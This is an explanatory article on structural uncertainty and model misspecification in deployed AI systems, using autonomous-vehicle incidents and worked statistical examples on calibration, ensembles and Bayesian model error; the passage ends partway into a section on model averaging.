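# Structural uncertainty in deployed AI decision systems: representing, detecting and calibrating it

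## How a deployed system can be confident and wrong

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model has the right form, meaning whether it uses the right variables, includes every outcome that can occur, and still holds under the conditions in which people now use it. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters, the numbers set in training, reproduces the process behind the data. AI systems that classify, forecast or act usually attach a confidence to each output, but that confidence comes from the same model whose form is in doubt, so a misspecified model can assign 99% confidence to its outputs and be wrong most of the time.

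Parameter uncertainty is what remains unknown about a model's parameter values. Sampling uncertainty is how much the fitted model would vary if its developers had drawn a different dataset from the same source. Both are defined by assuming that the model's form is correct, and both tend to shrink as data accumulate. Structural uncertainty need not shrink with more data. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from self-driving cars, because regulators and accident investigators publish details of what the software computed.

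### A robotaxi and a school bus

On August 20, 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, released software that sometimes caused its driverless cars to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on. Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The new software changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. Combined with the new predictions, it sometimes led a stopped car to compute that it was blocking a priority vehicle and move out of the way.

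The cars detected the bus and yielded to it, and Waymo reported that their sensors worked throughout. The error was in the software, which could in effect treat a bus that was letting children on or off as a bus waiting to leave. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It disclosed no probability for the mistaken judgement, so outsiders can tell that the software was confident enough to move the car but not how confident it was.

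Engineers found the cause in October, and by November 17 Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the road, but cars continued to pass buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is reviewing whether the update was adequate, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The causes of the later incidents are still under review and may differ from the original one.

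Waymo's filing contains no log of the software's outputs, so an older case is better for examining them. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and predicted each object's path from its class and past movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

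The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" several times before switching to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each switch also erased her tracking history, so although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object and predicted that she was either static or travelling along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

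Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. That many passes left little sampling uncertainty about what usually happens on that stretch of road, but they did not add the missing case to the design. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who was looking down toward her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react, which means the design depended on a person to catch what the model could not represent.

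### Where a structural error gets in

In a decision system, a model turns input from sensors or records into a prediction, and a score expresses confidence in that prediction. A threshold converts the score into a choice, which leads to an action. The people who maintain the model then receive feedback in the form of some record of the outcome. A wrong assumption can enter at any of these steps.

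In the Tempe crash, part of the fault was in the input. The software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, so its path prediction lacked the variable that mattered most, her movement across the road. The rest of the fault was in the model, which had no goal to assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes and must divide its scores among ten digits so that they sum to one. If a squashed bug covers the page, some digit still gets the highest score. Rudner and Toner argue that adding a "none of the above" class is hard because developers have no data that covers everything it would have to include. Such a class also helps only if the system responds appropriately to what is assigned to it. Uber's software had an "other" class, which did not help because the software treated anything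 in it as static and disregarded it unless it stood directly in the car's path.

Thresholds reflect assumptions about which mistakes are common and how much harm they do. In two 2024 crashes that killed three people, for example, a Ford in BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. BlueCruise is a hands-free driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that its emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera together. In the Philadelphia crash, the combined sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with low confidence that it was a threat, and requested no braking. Above 65 mph, the cruise control also does not slow for any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors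 can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a road sign endangers the traffic behind.

So a low score can do the same damage as a high one. The software was unsure that there was an obstacle, and the car carried on exactly as it would have on an empty road. (The NTSB attributed the drivers' own failure to respond to distraction in one case, and in the other to a mix of impairment, likely phone use and speeding.)

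A system can respond wrongly to a correct prediction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on April 20, 2026, one of its unoccupied cars detected flood water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and continued at reduced speed. A more accurate flood probability might not have changed the outcome, because the fault was in how the car responded to the detection.

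A human check can fail too. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from January 12, 2026, after the school-bus repair. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The software appropriately handed over the decision, but the worker's answer was wrong.

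Feedback is the part designers can most easily neglect, and a manufacturer that does not hear about its system's failures will keep trusting the system's confidence scores. Ford learned of the first BlueCruise crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the second about a month later, when investigators called.

Copying a system makes these problems worse because every copy has the same structural errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described how seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, 2026. The cars ran the same software, so all seven repeated one structural error, whereas seven human drivers would have made separate mistakes.

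### Calibration and its arithmetic

The usual test of a confidence score is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies in a specified population of cases. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that screens photographs of the retina for disease. If the system is well calibrated, eight in ten of the images to which it gives an 80% chance of disease should show disease. Doctors can use such a number to decide on follow-up, which should differ between a patient with a 30% chance of disease and one with a 0.1% chance, even though both are "probably healthy".

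In the table's invented example, a classifier assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 predictions and is right on 80 of them.

| Cases | Forecasts | Stated confidence | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80% |
| Familiar inputs | 90 | 80% | 78 | 87% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 10 | 80% | 2 | 20% |

The first row shows perfect calibration. The other two rows split the same cases by a property that the classifier does not use. The 80% figure is wrong for both groups, and badly wrong for unfamiliar inputs. Calibration across a population is little evidence of calibration within any part of it that nobody has examined separately.

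Expected calibration error turns the comparison into one figure. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose the classifier makes another 100 forecasts at 95% and gets 85 right. The first bin has a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 0.10, so with equal weights the calibration error is 0.05. For the table alone, the error is 0 because all 100 forecasts fall into the first bin, where the gap is 0.

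A forecaster can achieve that zero without knowing much, by always stating the average. Proper scoring rules guard against this by applying a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. In the table, each of the 80 correct cases contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 20 wrong ones contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16.

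A line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If the event has true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when q = p. The score also rewards distinguishing more likely cases from less likely ones. A classifier that stated 87% on the familiar inputs and 20% on the unfamiliar ones would have an expected calibration error of almost zero, like the original, but its Brier score would be 0.12 instead of 0.16.

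Modern classifiers are trained with a proper scoring rule, a logarithmic penalty called cross-entropy, which discourages confident mistakes. As Rudner and Toner point out, discouraging them on the training data does not guarantee calibrated forecasts. None of these measures can account for outcomes that nobody recorded.

### When the cases change

A calibration record describes past cases. It carries over to future cases if the two are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nothing would show which came first. Cases that all come from one fixed source are exchangeable. Forecasting guarantees commonly rely on exchangeability, as Trivedi and Nord (2025) note in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, but deployment tends to break it.

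Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If unfamiliar inputs in the earlier table rise from a tenth of the cases to half, the classifier still assigns a probability of 80% every time, but is now right only about 53% of the time. Its probabilities were already wrong for each kind of input, but the errors averaged out in the old mix of cases. The classifier would have stayed calibrated if it had assigned the correct probability to each kind of input.

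Ford's braking system did well in the standard tests with a stopped car ahead, but the fastest of those tests ran at about 50 mph. The two fatal crashes on the road happened at 72 and 75 mph.

Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, so even a model that was right becomes wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) gives a medical example of both covariate shift and concept shift. A model that predicts disease can degrade because the hospital starts to draw patients from a different area, which is mainly covariate shift. It can also degrade because doctors change how they diagnose, so that the same patient now receives a different label, which is concept shift. Retraining on a broader mix of old records could help with the covariate shift but would do little for the concept shift.

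In the school-bus failure, Waymo changed the software while the buses behaved as they always had, so it fits neither heading. Any good record the cars had around buses came from the previous release. With frequent updates, software changes may be the most common way for exchangeability to fail.

### Two kinds of unknown unknown

People use the phrase "unknown unknown" for two different things. One is a confident error, a wrong output given with high confidence. The system gives no warning, but a right answer exists and someone can supply it. If the zip-code reader reads a sloppy 7 as a 1 with 99% confidence, a person who looks at the envelope can correct it. People can therefore count confident errors, but only by checking cases that looked safe.

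The other is an unconceived possibility, an outcome or mechanism that the model has no way to represent, such as the bug on the page. Asking people to label more pages with the digits 0 to 9 will not reveal the bug, because none of those digits is the correct label. Fauriat explains that this kind of error is hard to see because an error bar describes variation inside the model's specification. Anything outside the specification "does not appear at all", so it does not widen the bar.

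The Tempe crash involved both problems. The system had a pedestrian class, so a correct label could have fixed its confusion of a pedestrian with a bicycle. But its design did not include the possibility that a pedestrian might be crossing the road mid-block, so correcting the class would have repaired only part of the prediction. Human drivers were familiar with that possibility. A possibility is "unconceived" relative to a particular model, and people outside the model can often, though not always, supply what it lacks.

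In 2011 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Hauke Riesch proposed a five-level scale that orders these distinctions. The examples here are from driving.

| Level | What is uncertain | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Future events | What will happen, even if the model is right | Whether this pedestrian steps out in the next second |
| 2. Model parameters | The values inside the model | How fast people usually walk |
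| 3. Model structure | Which of several models is right | Whether people cross only at crosswalks or anywhere |
| 4. Acknowledged inadequacies | Limits that the modellers know of and have not modelled | Ford's doubt that its sensors would recognise a stopped car at night at highway speed |
| 5. Unknown inadequacies | Limits nobody has noticed | The school-bus behaviour, before September 2025 |

Level 1 is what many authors call aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that they treat as irreducible. The rest is epistemic, due to lack of knowledge. Structural uncertainty covers levels 3 to 5, with less evidence available at each successive level. At level 3, engineers can test rival models against data. At level 4, they can at least write the limit down and keep the system away from it, as Waymo did after the flood by restricting where and when its cars drive. At level 5, they can identify examples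 only in hindsight.

Other fields have their own names for structural uncertainty. Physicists call much of it systematic uncertainty, the possible error that shifts every measurement in the same way and that repetition does not average out. Engineers speak of model-form uncertainty, policy analysts of deep uncertainty, and economists of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Confusing different kinds of uncertainty has practical effects. Trivedi and Nord use the term "construct drift" for researchers' habit of computing an uncertainty for one thing and citing it to support a claim about another. In one of their examples, researchers report the variance over a model's outputs as though it measured uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Several models that share a wrong assumption can produce similar outputs that are all wrong.

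## Separating parameter, sampling and misspecification uncertainty

The error caused by a wrong assumption is easiest to measure when the truth is known. Suppose inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each outcome y equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who does not know this collects 10,000 points and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. The model is misspecified because no straight line can follow a parabola, and simple arithmetic gives the line's error at each x.

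### Four models and the gaps between them

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates the sources of error by distinguishing the true process from three models. The true process is the actual distribution of outcomes at each input, here the parabola with its noise. The best-in-class model is the member of the chosen family that an analyst would pick with unlimited data. The ideal fit is the member that best fits the available data, and the trained model is the one the training procedure produces.

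The best-in-class straight line has slope E[x³]/E[x²], where E means the average over all inputs. The numerator is zero because the cubes of positive and negative inputs cancel, so the line is flat. Its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. At x = 1 the true mean is 1, so the line is too low there by about 0.67.

The ideal fit to 10,000 points is very close to that flat line. Least squares has an exact solution, so in this example the trained model and the ideal fit are the same. Neural networks have no such solution. Their training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights.

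| Gap | Name | Size at x = 1 in the example | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process to best-in-class model | Misspecification, or approximation error | 0.67 | A different model family |
| Best-in-class model to ideal fit | Sampling uncertainty | About 0.007 | More data |
| Ideal fit to trained model | Training variability | None | Better training, or averaging several runs |

A standard error is the usual estimate of how far off a fit may be because the data are finite. For the line at x = 1, it is about 0.06 with 100 points, 0.006 with 10,000 and 0.0006 with a million, but the actual error is about 0.67 in all three cases. Adding an x² term to the model reduces the error at x = 1 to around 0.003 with the same 10,000 points.

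Haußmann and colleagues add another gap, between the process that generated the training data and the process in deployment. More data from the first process cannot close this gap. They also caution that the gaps are not strictly separable. For example, a larger dataset can make training more or less stable.

Misspecification also makes a model more sensitive to covariate shift. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is not linear. If x ranged from 0 to 1, the best line for the same parabola would have a slope of 1 instead of 0. Two teams using different ranges of x could therefore fit the same model to the same process and report contradictory slopes with tiny standard errors, even though neither made an arithmetic error.

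A narrow range of inputs can hide misspecification completely. A parabola is nearly straight between x = 0.9 and x = 1, so 10,000 noisy points from that range would give no usable evidence of curvature. The fitted line would still predict about −0.9 at x = 0, where the true mean is 0, with a standard error of only 0.03. Ford's braking tests had a similar limit because they covered only speeds well below highway speed.

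### What the reported uncertainty leaves out

Many systems report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, and compute both from a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. A Bayesian posterior over a model's parameters θ gives one, and so does an ensemble of separately trained networks. The law of total variance then splits the spread of the prediction in two:

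Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ])

The first term is the noise variance averaged over the candidate models, and software reports it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term measures how much the candidates' mean predictions differ, and software reports it as epistemic uncertainty.

For the fitted line at x = 1, the first term is about 0.099 and the second about 0.00004. The noise actually has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prediction is off by 0.67. An analyst relying on the two terms would instead conclude that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31 and that there is almost nothing left to learn.

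The expected squared error shows what is missing. Let f be the true mean at x, ŷ the prediction, and m the average prediction over all the datasets that the analyst might have drawn. Then

y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

After squaring and averaging, the cross terms drop out, because new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training data, and because ŷ averages to m. That leaves

E[(y − ŷ)²] = noise variance + bias² + variance of ŷ

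where the bias is m − f. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, match the noise to aleatoric uncertainty and put both of the other terms under epistemic uncertainty. The variance is uncertainty from estimation, and the bias is uncertainty about the model.

The law of total variance has a term for noise and a term that resembles the variance of ŷ. It cannot have a term for bias, because bias is a distance from the true mean f and every quantity in the law comes from the candidate models.

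The bias ends up in the noise estimate instead. The analyst estimates noise from the residuals, the gaps between the line and the data, and least squares treats the whole of each gap as noise even where the curve caused most of it. The average squared residual is

E[(x² − 1/3)²] + 0.1² = 4/45 + 0.01 ≈ 0.099

and its square root is 0.31, three times the true noise. Nine tenths of the reported noise variance is really misspecification. The next table gives the correct decomposition with 10,000 points, next to the total that the analyst reports.

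| Input | True noise | Bias² | Variance of ŷ | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.00001 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| x = 0.58 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| x = 1 | 0.010 | 0.444 | 0.00005 | 0.454 | 0.099 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.00002 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

On average the reported total is right, which is why aggregate checks tend to miss this kind of error. Consider a nominal 90% prediction interval, 1/3 ± 1.645 × 0.314, which runs from −0.18 to 0.85. It contains about 91% of all outcomes, so a test of overall coverage would pass it. At x = 1, outcomes centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the top of the interval is 1.5 standard deviations below that centre, so the interval contains only about 7% of them. Its coverage is about 98% for inputs between −0.9 and 0.9 and about a third for the tenth of inputs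 outside that range. (Standard conformal intervals, which take their width from past errors, guarantee overall coverage but not coverage at each input.)

With a single input, the analyst could catch the mistake by plotting residuals against x, since those near x = 1 would average +0.67. This gets harder with more inputs. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Enno Mammen which implies, roughly, that in models with many inputs the residuals look consistent with the model's assumptions, whatever the true errors are. A misspecified model can therefore pass the usual residual checks.

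Squared error also evaluates only the predicted mean, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the distribution has the right shape. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, give the example of a road that forks. A driving model that assumes a single bell curve for the car's path predicts the average of left and right, so the car goes between the lanes even though the bias in the mean is zero. Detecting this error requires a proper scoring rule for the whole distribution, such as the logarithmic penalty, which has its own version of the split into noise, bias and variance.

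### Why a posterior becomes certain about a wrong line

In Bayesian terms, parameter uncertainty is the spread of parameter values that remain plausible given one dataset. Sampling uncertainty is the spread of estimates across repeated datasets. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the two match under mild conditions if the model is correct and the dataset is large. This is why people can usually read a 90% Bayesian interval as one that would contain the true parameter in 90% of repeated studies.

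Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior still narrows to a single point when the model is wrong, just as it does when the model is correct. That point is the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. This divergence is the average logarithmic score that a forecaster loses by using the model instead of the truth. Among straight lines, the closest member is the flat line at 1/3.

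This certainty comes from small differences that add up. For two flat lines, one at 1/3 and one at 0.35, both with noise of 0.31, each data point adds an average of only 0.0014 to the log odds in favour of the first. Over 10,000 points this adds up to 14, or odds of about a million to one. The same happens to every other line, so nearly all the probability ends up very close to the best one.

With the correct noise level, the parabola would beat the best line by about 1.15 per data point on the same scale, or roughly 11,500 over the whole dataset. The posterior reflects none of this evidence because it only compares straight lines with each other, and their probabilities must sum to one.

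Using a more flexible model does not fully protect against this either. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates in the same way in families with infinitely many parameters when the truth lies outside what the prior allows.

So the posterior has the right centre, if the aim is to find the best line, but its width is generally wrong. Across datasets, the variance of a fitted parameter is approximately

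V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

where n is the number of data points. V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak, and J measures how much its gradient varies from one data point to the next. Statisticians call this expression the sandwich, with J as the filling. The variance of the posterior is V⁻¹/n. In a correct model J equals V, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹/n and parameter uncertainty matches sampling uncertainty. In a wrong model J and V generally differ, so the two come apart.

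For the slope of the line, the difference depends on where the large residuals are. The usual formula assumes that the size of a residual r has nothing to do with x, and gives a variance of

E[r²] / (n E[x²]) ≈ 0.297 / n

The sandwich keeps each residual together with its input:

E[r²x²] / (n E[x²]²) ≈ 0.449 / n

Here E[x²] is 1/3 and E[r²x²] is 1/7 − 2/15 + 1/27 + 0.01/3, or about 0.050. E[r²x²] is larger than it would be if residual size did not depend on x, because the largest residuals occur near x = −1 and x = 1, where a point has the most leverage over the slope. With 10,000 points, the slope's true sampling spread is 0.0067, which is 23% larger than the 0.0054 given by the usual formula. A nominal 90% interval from that formula would contain the best slope about 82% of the time.

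About 93% of this variance in the slope would remain if the noise disappeared. Buja and colleagues show that when the true relationship is curved and the inputs are random, the slope varies from sample to sample even in data with no noise, because each new set of x values falls differently along the curve and changes the slope of the fitted line.

The usual interval can also be too wide. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the analyst estimates a mean while assuming that the data have a standard deviation of 1. If it is really 2, a 90% credible interval contains the mean about 59% of the time, and if it is really 0.5, about 99.9% of the time. Buja and colleagues found errors in both directions in real data when they compared the usual and sandwich standard errors in a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. Depending on the variable, the sandwich error was from 42%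 smaller to 84% larger than the usual one. The link between homelessness and industrial land use looked convincing with the usual standard error but not with the sandwich error.

However, the sandwich estimator corrects only the estimate of sampling uncertainty. At x = 1, it raises the fitted line's standard error from 0.0063 to 0.0074, while the line's error there is 0.67.

### What a deep ensemble missed

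A straight-line model is easy to fault, but most people who deploy AI systems use neural networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) tested how well such networks separate the kinds of uncertainty in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main example is the deep ensemble, a set of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starts. The networks' disagreement is used as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

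The test function is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

with x between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4 the curve is hard to learn and there is little noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth and the noise is large. A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty properly would report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

The ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, a mean and a noise variance. For comparison, the researchers built a "reference distribution". They could generate fresh data at will, so they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each from different random seeds, 200 in all. Differences in predictions across datasets measure sampling uncertainty, and differences across seeds on the same dataset measure training variability. The distance from the average prediction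 to the known curve is the bias.

On the left of the range, the ensemble's mean was visibly wrong. The ensemble nonetheless reported low epistemic uncertainty there, along with a large amount of noise that did not exist. The averages over the whole range were:

| Quantity | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reported by the ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance of the reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
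| Ensemble's average bias | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Error in the ensemble's noise estimate | 0.235 | 0.122 |

With 100 points, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance, and with 500 it was a little under a third. Removing the differences between datasets from the reference brought the two variances much closer. This fits with the practice of training all ensemble members on the same data, which makes their disagreement reflect training variability and almost none of the sampling uncertainty.

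Even the full reference variance would not include the bias. An average bias of 0.147 means an average squared bias of at least 0.022, which is three times the variance estimated from the ensemble.

The phantom noise has the same origin as in the straight-line example. Jiménez and colleagues give the expected value of the noise variance that such a network learns:

E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

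Here σ²(x) is the true noise variance, f(x) the true mean and f̂(x) the network's prediction, so the squared error of the mean is added to the estimated noise variance. Unlike with the straight line, this happens separately at each input. If the analyst had fitted the flat line together with a noise level that could vary with x, the estimated noise variance at x = 1 would have been near 0.45, and a 90% interval there would have contained nearly every outcome. The total uncertainty would have been right, but the part caused by the model's error would have been labelled as noise. The label matters when deciding what to do next, because an engineer who believes that an error is irreducible noise has no reason to change the model.

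Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. Their results suggest that this is not safe for every method. Of the eight methods they tested with 100 points, two of the Bayesian methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, reported average variances of about 2.1 and 4.2, roughly fifty and a hundred times the reference. The researchers attribute such high values to the methods' failure to learn the function. Ensembles, by contrast, typically underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

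They also used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the outcome. They could not draw new datasets from the same source, so they split the data into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training variability, while the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. The shortfall in variance therefore appears in real data too, though it is smaller.

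The taxi evidence for inflated noise is weaker. The ensemble's average noise estimate was almost equal to the benchmark, although the gaps were larger where the model was more biased. The benchmark came from networks trained on the full data, so any bias remaining in those networks would count as true noise.

### Flexible networks still have bias

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, so the best network in its class should be almost identical to the truth. Defenders of the usual estimates can therefore argue that misspecification is a problem for simple models such as straight lines, and that the only uncertainty left for a large network is about its parameters. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error vanishes in such families, but they reply that a good member of the family is of little use if training does not reach it.

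Developers regularise networks, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early, so that chance features of a finite dataset affect them less. Regularisation lowers variance, and with it an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but raises bias, which that estimate cannot capture. The researchers attribute the ensemble's error on the wiggly left side of the test function to regularisation, and the same smoothing partly explains the low uncertainty estimate there.

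This estimation bias is not strictly misspecification, because some setting of the weights could come close to the curve. It can also shrink with more data, and in the test it fell by about a third between 100 and 500 points. The distinction makes little difference to someone who relies on a network already in use, because the predictions are still off in a consistent direction and the reported uncertainty does not include this bias.

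The premise is also open to doubt. Kato and colleagues point out that the approximation theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and that the network may need an exponential number of hidden units.

Gruber and colleagues make what is probably the more important objection in practice. The theorem is about functions of the inputs that the network receives. If a variable z affects the outcome and nobody recorded it, a network of any size can at best learn the average over z, and the law of total variance gives

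Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + E[bias(x, z)²]

where bias(x, z) is the error from predicting without z. Once again a systematic error appears as noise. The averages conceal further problems, because the noise may be larger for some values of z than for others, which makes intervals too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. In the Tempe crash, for instance, a more flexible path predictor could not have recovered the tracking history that Uber's software had deleted.

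### Does the noise belong to the world or to the model?

The argument so far assumes that true noise exists. Critics of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty object that noise is only what remains after someone chooses a model and its inputs. Gruber and colleagues note that even a die roll, the standard example of pure chance, would be predictable to anyone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are separable only relative to a model and its data.

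In the parabola example, the measured noise depends on the model. A straight line leaves noise of 0.31, and adding an x² term reduces it to 0.1. If the remaining noise came from an unrecorded switch that adds 0.1 to half of the outcomes and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, an analyst who recorded the switch would find no noise. Haußmann and colleagues accordingly define aleatoric uncertainty as what a chosen modelling framework treats as irreducible. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard physics holds that the randomness is real and no richer model could remove it.

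The objection weakens the case against ensembles less than it may seem to. Gruber et al. and Jiménez et al. both define aleatoric uncertainty by the true distribution of outcomes given the recorded inputs. That definition depends on which inputs are recorded, but not on the model family. If x is the only recorded input, the noise is 0.1, and an analyst who reports 0.31 is wrong. The objection does rule out treating an aleatoric estimate as a permanent limit on prediction.

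Researchers also disagree about whether misspecification counts as epistemic uncertainty. Kato and colleagues find that some include it, while many others define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the parameters, which excludes it. Those in the second group may be assuming that their model family contains the true model, or may not address the question. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it means that two papers can both report "epistemic uncertainty" and measure different things.

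Even with settled definitions, the data sometimes cannot show which structure is right. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Under Mendel's rules of inheritance, the second generation of a cross has four visible types in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A cruder rule, which ignores the parents and picks shape and colour with two weighted coin flips, gives the same ratio. More peas from the same cross would never distinguish the two rules, though a different cross would.

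McCormick also trained 60 small networks on simulated peas and had each predict the offspring of a cross that was missing from the training data. Even the networks with nearly the best test scores disagreed, with an average spread of 0.095 in their predicted probabilities. When McCormick added labelled data from more crosses, including the missing one, the spread fell to 0.029. Disagreement between training runs therefore gave some warning of the structural doubt in this case. But an analyst could not have determined from the figure of 0.095 whether to grow more of the same peas or make a different cross.

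## Representing the chance that the model is wrong

An analyst who accepts that a model may have the wrong form still has to quantify that doubt. Engineers who work with physical simulators have done this for decades by estimating the simulator's error together with its parameters.

### Adding the error to the model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out the standard version. An observation z, taken under conditions x, is

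z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here f is the simulator, θ its unknown parameters and δ the discrepancy, the systematic gap between the simulator and the real system. The usual prior for δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, normally with mean zero. The analyst chooses how large δ is likely to be and how quickly it can change. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior for θ and δ.

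*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) tests a discrepancy term on noisy data simulated from a three-parameter model of blood flow in arteries. It fits a two-parameter model that lacks one of the resistances. Without the term, a larger missing resistance led to a more biased estimate of the remaining one and a greater overestimate of the noise. With it, the posterior covered the true parameter values and the noise estimate was accurate. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the residuals still follow a smooth pattern after calibration, or when the simulator leaves out effects that engineers know to be important.

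The weakness is that observations only inform the sum of the model f and the discrepancy δ. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use the example of a machine that turns effort x into work, with a model βx that ignores friction. If some slope β and discrepancy δ(x) fit the data, then any other slope β′ fits equally well with the discrepancy δ(x) + (β − β′)x, so more data cannot settle which slope is right. With a generic Gaussian process for δ, they predicted correctly within the range of the data, but they recovered the machine's true efficiency only with a realistic prior on δ. For example, an engineer who knows that friction losses become negligible at low effort can read the efficiency from the slope near zero.

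The analyst also needs prior knowledge outside the range of the data, because a zero-mean discrepancy returns to zero there. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola between −1 and 1, a discrepancy term would correct the line almost perfectly inside that range. At x = 2, where the true mean is 4, the forecast would be close to the fitted line again, and the analyst's prior would mostly determine the width of its error bar.

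A neural network's weights have no physical meaning, so it matters little if they trade off against the discrepancy. But extrapolation is still limited, so a correction that developers fit to a system's logged errors helps only in conditions similar to those in the log.

### Averaging several models

An analyst who cannot describe the error may still be able to build rival models. Bayesian model averaging combines their forecasts, weighting each model M_k by its posterior probability:

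P(M_k | data) ∝ P(M_k) × P(data | M_k)

The last factor is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data when averaged over its own prior.

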